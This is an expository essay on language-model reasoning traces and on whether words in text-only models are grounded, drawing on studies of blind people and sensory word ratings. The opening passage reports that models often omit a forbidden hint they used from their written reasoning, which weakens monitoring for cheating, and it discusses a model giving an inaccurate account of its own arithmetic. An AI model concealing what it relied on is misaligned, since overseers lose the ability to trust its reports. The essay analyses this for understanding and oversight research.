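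These figures matter to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check for cheating. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model used a forbidden hint, and that a model which uses one mentions it a quarter of the time, while a model which doesn't never mentions one. If the text contains no mention of a hint, the chance that the model used one is

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16

The reader has learned very little from a text that doesn't mention the hint. A mention would have been strong evidence, so the text is still worth reading.

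Models may leave hints out of their written steps because they can copy an answer from the prompt in one pass, without writing anything down. But they may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results. The 25% and 39% figures therefore apply to information that a model can use in a single pass, and they probably overstate how much the text leaves out when the task is hard and the steps depend on one another. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates could be quite different in models trained in other ways.

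### Blocking "wait" and "hmm"

Chains of thought often contain expressions such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which make the model seem to have noticed a mistake. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested whether models need them. They used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, that had learned to reason by training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In one condition, they prevented the models from writing about 35 such words by setting the words' probability to zero. The table gives the share of correct answers on the first try, averaged over five runs.

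| Test | 1.5B, as usual | 1.5B, words blocked | 7B, as usual | 7B, words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 28.0% | 28.5% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 7.7% | 8.9% | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.1% | 10.1% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 89.5% |

Five of the eight scores rose, and the three that fell were all in mathematics. Blocking randomly chosen words gave lower scores than blocking words like "wait". Yu and colleagues also found that the models kept checking their work without these words, and concluded that "wait" is a surface cue and an unreliable sign of whether a model is checking its work.

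That conclusion is reasonable, but the improvements may instead come from the limit on answer length. The researchers cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, which is short for models of this type. If a model that can't write "wait" rechecks its work less often, it will finish more answers before the limit. The small model's score of 7.7% on MMLU-Pro supports this explanation. Most questions on that test have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and a lower score suggests that many runs never produced a usable answer. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether blocking the words improves the reasoning or only shortens it.

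### Whether to call it thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues object to using words like "thinking" for the steps a model writes out. They argue that such words lead people to trust the text as an explanation and to treat its length as a measure of effort. They prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens".

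Their best evidence comes from small networks that members of the group trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search program took to solve it, and the solution. The trained networks often reached the right solution after writing steps that broke the rules of the search. The researchers then trained other networks on steps from a different, unrelated maze. Even these steps helped. The networks did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

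This proves that intermediate text can improve answers without being valid reasoning, but it doesn't show how often that happens in a large model. The maze networks learned one narrow task from scratch, and their training gave the steps no meaning outside it. A large model has learned from millions of worked solutions in which the steps do lead to the answer. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4's text fell between these cases. The decoded letters clearly contributed to the final word, but many right answers followed steps that contained a mistake.

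*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, also from 2025, reports evidence for the human comparison. Andrea de Varda and colleagues timed people on seven kinds of task, from arithmetic to relational reasoning, and counted the tokens that reasoning models wrote on the same problems. Within each kind of task, problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens. The models also wrote the most on the kinds of task that took people the longest.

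Kean and Fedorenko, who both argue that people don't reason in words, were among de Varda's co-authors. Their view is consistent with the study, which compares how much work a problem takes, not the form of that work. This also limits what the study can show, because almost any step-by-step method takes longer on harder problems. An ordinary program for long multiplication takes more steps when the numbers are longer, as a person does, but nobody would infer from this that the program thinks. The length of a model's text can also depend on things other than the number of steps needed. For example, OpenAI's o1 wrote more when the answer to a cipher was an unlikely sentence.

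Researchers could write a simple program for each task, count its steps on each problem, and test whether those counts predict how many tokens the models use as well as human solution times do. If adding the human times still improved the prediction, the models would share some difficulties with people that the problems themselves don't explain. Until then, the result is good evidence against Kambhampati's suggestion that the length of a model's reasoning is unrelated to a problem's difficulty, but weak evidence that models and people solve problems in the same way.

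### When people explain their own choices

People's explanations of themselves are not always accurate either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The stockings were identical, but the pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the pair on the far left 12%. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers asked.

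Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people often don't observe the causes of their own choices, and instead work out a plausible reason from general ideas about why anyone would choose one thing over another. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who hear only a description of an experiment often give the same reasons as the participants. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 fits this description well. Claude gave the explanation anyone would give for how someone else added the numbers, but it had added them differently.

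The parallel is weaker when the explanation concerns a person's deliberate steps. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often know what they were paying attention to and what intermediate results they reached, even if they don't know what produced those results. A bookkeeper who says "I carried the one" usually did carry it. People also learn the school method of addition by using it, so their general idea of how addition works tends to match what they do. Claude, however, learned the explanation from text about people, who add differently than Claude does.

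A model's failure to mention a hint is harder to classify, because it could be a lack of self-knowledge or dishonesty, and we can't tell which from the experiment. If a shopper fails to mention position, we think of it as a lack of self-knowledge. If a student copies from an answer key and invents a calculation to match, we call it dishonest, because the student knows about the key. The hint was as plain in the prompt as an answer key, but that doesn't show that the model could detect the hint's effect on its answer.

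The closest human counterpart to a chain of thought is the working that someone writes on paper during a calculation. Both can help produce the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. A chain of thought is easier to test than a person's working. A researcher can stop a model after it has written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", change the 1 to a 2 and let it continue. If the model then answers 105 instead of the correct 95, it was relying on the written step. If it still answers 95, it either corrected the mistake or got the answer some other way. A pupil would remember having written a 1, but the model has only the altered text to continue from. The researcher can also repeat the test as often as needed.

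## What colour words mean to people born blind and to language models

People born blind have colour words but have never seen a colour, the reverse of people with severe aphasia, who can reason with very few words. They are therefore a good test of the claim that a word gets its meaning from its user's bodily, emotional and social experience. If the claim is true, a language model that has only read about red means nothing by "red", however sensibly it uses the word, but it is then also hard to say what a person born blind means by it.

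### What a system with only words might lack

The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Codebreakers sometimes decipher a dead language in a similar way, but they already speak another language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thought nobody could learn a first language this way.

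Harnad's remedy was grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. Only a basic stock of words needs a direct connection through the senses. Someone who can already pick out horses and stripes could recognise a zebra the first time they saw one if they had been told it is a horse with stripes. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's target was symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, which Harnad hoped would connect names to things. But his networks were supposed to learn from sensory input, and a model trained only on text has none.

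In 1945, the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote that seeing a colour partly consists in taking up a bodily attitude towards it, so red and blue call for different ways of looking and moving. The American philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin wrote about a "felt sense", the bodily feeling of a meaning not yet put into words. A poet stuck for a line may reject several good ones because they don't fit the feeling, then recognise the right one when it comes. Connecting a camera to a computer would not give it a felt sense, because a felt sense is more than an ability to tell things apart.

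Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that, for most purposes, the meaning of a word is its use in shared activities. In an example near the start of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone takes a slip marked "five red apples" to a shop. The shopkeeper finds "red" on a chart next to a colour sample and counts out five apples that match it. Wittgenstein doubted that "red" or "pain" gets its meaning from a private sensation, because nobody can compare one person's sensation with another's.

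Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply a related view to language models in *Large Models of What?* (2024). They describe language as something people do, which no collection of text can fully capture. They say that models lack a body, participation with other people, and precariousness, by which they mean that a living speaker has something to lose. For example, someone who apologises badly to a friend may lose the friend, a risk that a model doesn't face when it writes an apology.

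A shop robot that fetched red apples on request would have the connection Harnad asks for and some of the shared activity Wittgenstein describes. It would still have no felt sense and nothing at stake. So a finding about colour vision can count against one of these views and leave the others untouched. (In the list of seven differences by Quattrociocchi and colleagues, "grounding" is closest to Harnad's concern and "value" to Birhane and McGann's.)

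### Sorting animals without having seen them

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might take yellow to be a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what people born blind know about appearance. In the study, 20 blind and 20 sighted adults sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' figures.

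| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described their piles (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The numbers in the last column are higher when people use few words and agree on them. Sighted people could describe a colour pile in a word or two, such as "black and white", but gave long and varied descriptions of shapes. Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour and most about shape. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have agreed most about colour.

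Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. The blind participants' mistakes support this. Half of them said that a hippo has fur, as most land mammals do, but they were no more likely than sighted people to give a bird fur. Asked to pick the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, while 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Most sighted people said that sharks have skin, while 55% of blind people correctly said scales, which are too fine to see easily on a shark.

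Colour is hard to infer, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. But that doesn't explain why blind people had not picked up the colours from conversation. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and replied that sighted people's language is not much help in learning the typical colours of animals. This is plausible, because people seldom mention that an elephant is grey when everyone can see it. So how easy something is to describe is a poor measure of how often people describe it. The reply weakens the case against learning from descriptions, since blind people may not hear the relevant ones, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the hippo and the giraffe.

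### Colours that have a reason

Blind people do much better when there is a reason for an object's colour. In a 2021 study, Kim, Bedny and others found that blind and sighted people both expect two stop signs to be more alike in colour than two cars. The researchers also described invented objects, such as a spiky green gem the size of a hand, and asked how likely another one was to be the same colour. The two groups gave the same answers, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way*, though nobody could have remembered a description of these objects.

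Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a book of fairy tales and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help one object serve its purpose but would be useless or distracting on the other. Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for the objects that benefit from them, by about the same margin.

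The table shows how closely their answers agreed. The last column compares only the differences within pairs, such as how many more colours the fairy tales had than the manual.

| Compared | Correlation across all objects | Correlation of differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
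| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

GPT-4's differences within pairs were closer to those of blind people than to those of sighted people, as one might expect if GPT-4 and blind people had both learned from language. With only 30 pairs, the gap between 0.60 and 0.23 could be partly chance. Some of GPT-4's answers also differed from those of both groups. For example, its number of colours for scrapbooking tape was huge compared with its other answers, while people put the tape near the average.

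The explanations differed too. Sighted people mentioned books they owned, and blind people reasoned that colours catch a child's attention. Hauptman and colleagues describe GPT-4 as trained only on text, yet it began its explanation for the manual with "Most I've seen", a phrase it presumably learned from people who had seen manuals.

People born blind also share some of sighted people's stranger intuitions about colour. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. However, in an experiment described in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour when sorting them into groups.

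These findings count against the view that nobody can know much about red without seeing it. But they do not show that words alone are enough, because people born blind have two things that a model trained only on text lacks. They have grounded many other words through touch, sound and movement, and new words can build on those, as Harnad's zebra shows. They also take part in shared activities in which colour matters. *Consensus Paper* gives the example of a blind person matching a shirt to trousers, who has a reason to care whether they match.

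### Rating words for senses a model doesn't have

The largest comparison of models and people on this subject is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which used two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words for general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses and by moving five parts of the body. The sixth sense is interoception, the sensing of the inside of one's body, as in hunger. For a flower, people might rate how much they experience it by smelling it or by using their legs.

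Xu and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with about 4,400 words in the tasks on the senses and movement. At first the models replied that they had no body and so could not experience anything. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The study therefore tests how well the models can describe human experience, and it can't show whether they have experiences of their own.

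The first version of the paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives correlations with people's average ratings for the two OpenAI models:

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by seeing | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced by using a foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Middle value, 7 general qualities | 0.64 | 0.77 |
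| Middle value, 11 senses and body parts | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings were as close to one person's as another person's would be. They found no sign that the model's ratings were further away in 16 of 28 comparisons for general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for parts of the body. All six of these results for the senses and body parts came from GPT-4, and one was for interoception.

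Matching another person is a modest achievement, because individual ratings are noisy. Suppose each person's ratings correlate at r with the average, and people depart from the average in unrelated ways. Two people's ratings will then correlate at only

r × r

If each person's ratings correlate with the average at 0.7 (an invented figure), two people's ratings will correlate with each other at 0.49. A model whose ratings also correlate with the average at 0.7, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, will agree with each person just as well. For actions with the hand and arm, GPT-4 passed the test of agreeing with people as well as they agree with each other, although its ratings correlated with the average at only 0.66. Correlation with the average is therefore the better measure of what a model still gets wrong.

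### Whether pictures made the difference

Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text. It improved on GPT-3.5 most in the ratings most closely related to sight, and how closely a rating relates to sight accounts for about 70% of the variation in its improvement. The figure is 26% when Gemini, also trained on images, is compared with PaLM 2, which was not. GPT-4's ratings for touch also improved, perhaps because people can see much of what they touch.

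However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI published little about how it had trained either. Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 had learned from pictures. Xu and colleagues, who collected their ratings in May and June 2023, treat it as a model trained on images. Hauptman and colleagues, who used a version dated June 2023, treat it as trained only on text. If Hauptman and colleagues are right, pictures cannot explain GPT-4's improvement.

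A later result also casts doubt on the explanation. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, which can take images as input. Its ratings for seeing correlated at −0.08 with people's, worse than GPT-3.5's. The researchers then trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, without adding pictures or sensors. On a separate set of words, the correlations between its ratings and people's rose above 0.8 for seven of the eleven senses and body parts. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ratings. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's ratings for body movements became more human-like too.

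The ratings came from people with bodies, so this training did pass on some information about bodily experience. But a model cannot learn from a few thousand ratings of other words that a shouter is someone you hear and that shouting uses the mouth. GPT-4o mini must have already learned that from its earlier training. It scored low at first partly because it failed to convert what it had learned into numerical ratings, an auxiliary demand of the task. Training on the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format improved the ratings much less, so the format mattered.

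Rating tasks may also hide a difference between people and models because they specify which property to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind for abstract words. It found a large and consistent gap between people and 21 newer models, and a smaller one when the models rated the words instead. This resembles the result for blind participants, who knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them. A model can have information about how something feels to people without mentioning it unprompted.

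### The octopus on the telegraph cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn what words mean from text alone. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. It cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. The octopus can manage small talk. But when the islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to real bears and sticks.

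One reply to Bender and Koller is that their octopus had read too little. A language model has been trained on many accounts of bears, sticks and improvised weapons, so it can give the islander sensible advice. Bender and Koller can answer that the model is repeating other people's advice. Both points are fair, and the remaining disagreement is about how well a model copes with situations that nobody has described.

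Hauptman and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on text learned which colours are alike, for example that red is closer to orange than to green. But these similarities don't determine which colour is which, because the distances between colours would stay the same if every colour moved one place around the colour wheel. Sentences about blood and ripe strawberries identify red only for a reader who can recognise blood or strawberries. A system that knows those things only through more sentences is still relying on the equivalent of Harnad's dictionary, though an extremely good one, in which words are defined by other words.

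*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) accepts this but argues that it doesn't rule out meaning. It holds that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn without contact with the things themselves. That fits rather well with what people born blind know about colour.

### Referring to something you have never met

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give a different reply. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence about the mathematician Peano. The ants have not said anything about him. The paper's other example is Luke, a student who has read one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with a proof by Gödel, and who repeats it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano, even though his only substantive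 belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel instead.

Luke's word refers to Peano because he learned it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Speakers also rely on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and call it a beech, they have made a mistake about beeches. Similarly, when a person born blind calls a green shirt red, they have said something false about its colour. They can rely on sighted people to settle which things are red.

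Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the usual argument against models fails. A model's training text consists of words with a history of use, and that history may be enough to connect the model's words to the world, though they do not claim to have proved this. A model's words refer in this way only if the model belongs to the community of speakers, and belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such an intention, as Luke does and ants do not. They also distinguish between a word referring and a speaker referring, and defend only the possibility that the model's words refer.

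They end with Izzy, a man isolated from birth in a chamber where his only sensory input is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. Izzy learns to write sensibly, and most people would probably agree that he can refer to Peano. The example shows that reference does not require the other senses, but one of Izzy's messages is "Get me out of here!", so he wants something and has a great deal at stake. Birhane and McGann could accept all of this and still deny that a model is a speaker.

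### Asking a model about pain

Suppose someone tells a model that they have had a tight pain in the chest and left arm for twenty minutes. They need the model to use "pain" correctly, by connecting this description with a possible heart attack and telling them to call an ambulance. The tests on blind people and the word ratings bear on this kind of use, and suggest that a system can learn a lot about an experience it has never had, as a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can recognise one.

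GPT-4's ratings for sensations inside the body resemble people's, which is encouraging, but its medical advice still needs to be tested. Knowing that people feel a headache inside the body doesn't help anyone decide whether a headache is dangerous. Doctors can check the advice against the eventual diagnoses without settling what the words mean to the model.

The colour studies also suggest where to look for errors. Hauptman and colleagues report that some smaller models call bananas green, because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. People may also write more about headaches caused by tumours than about the far more common ones that go away. If so, a model trained on such text could overestimate how often headaches have rare causes. Testers could check this by comparing the model's estimates with hospital records.

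The experiments provide very little evidence about whether the model's word "pain" refers to pain. That is a separate question, which depends on arguments like Mandelkern and Linzen's. The answer matters for deciding whether a model can make a claim or tell a lie, but much less for deciding whether to call an ambulance. People are right to leave a building when a smoke alarm beeps, even though the beep doesn't refer to fire as a word does.

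None of this evidence shows whether a model feels anything. Harnad accepted that a system could pass all his tests for grounding and still lack subjective meaning. Models' descriptions of themselves don't settle the question either. GPT-4 wrote to one group of researchers that it had no body, and with another group it wrote as if it had seen instruction manuals. We would expect both answers given its training text.

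Feeling does matter for a model's statements about itself. Wittgenstein suggested that a child who has hurt himself first cries, and that adults then teach him to say "it hurts" instead. A model has learned the sentence without any earlier crying for it to replace. Someone who asks how painful an operation will be can still make good use of a model's summary of what patients report, but has no reason to believe a claim that the model itself knows how much the operation hurts.
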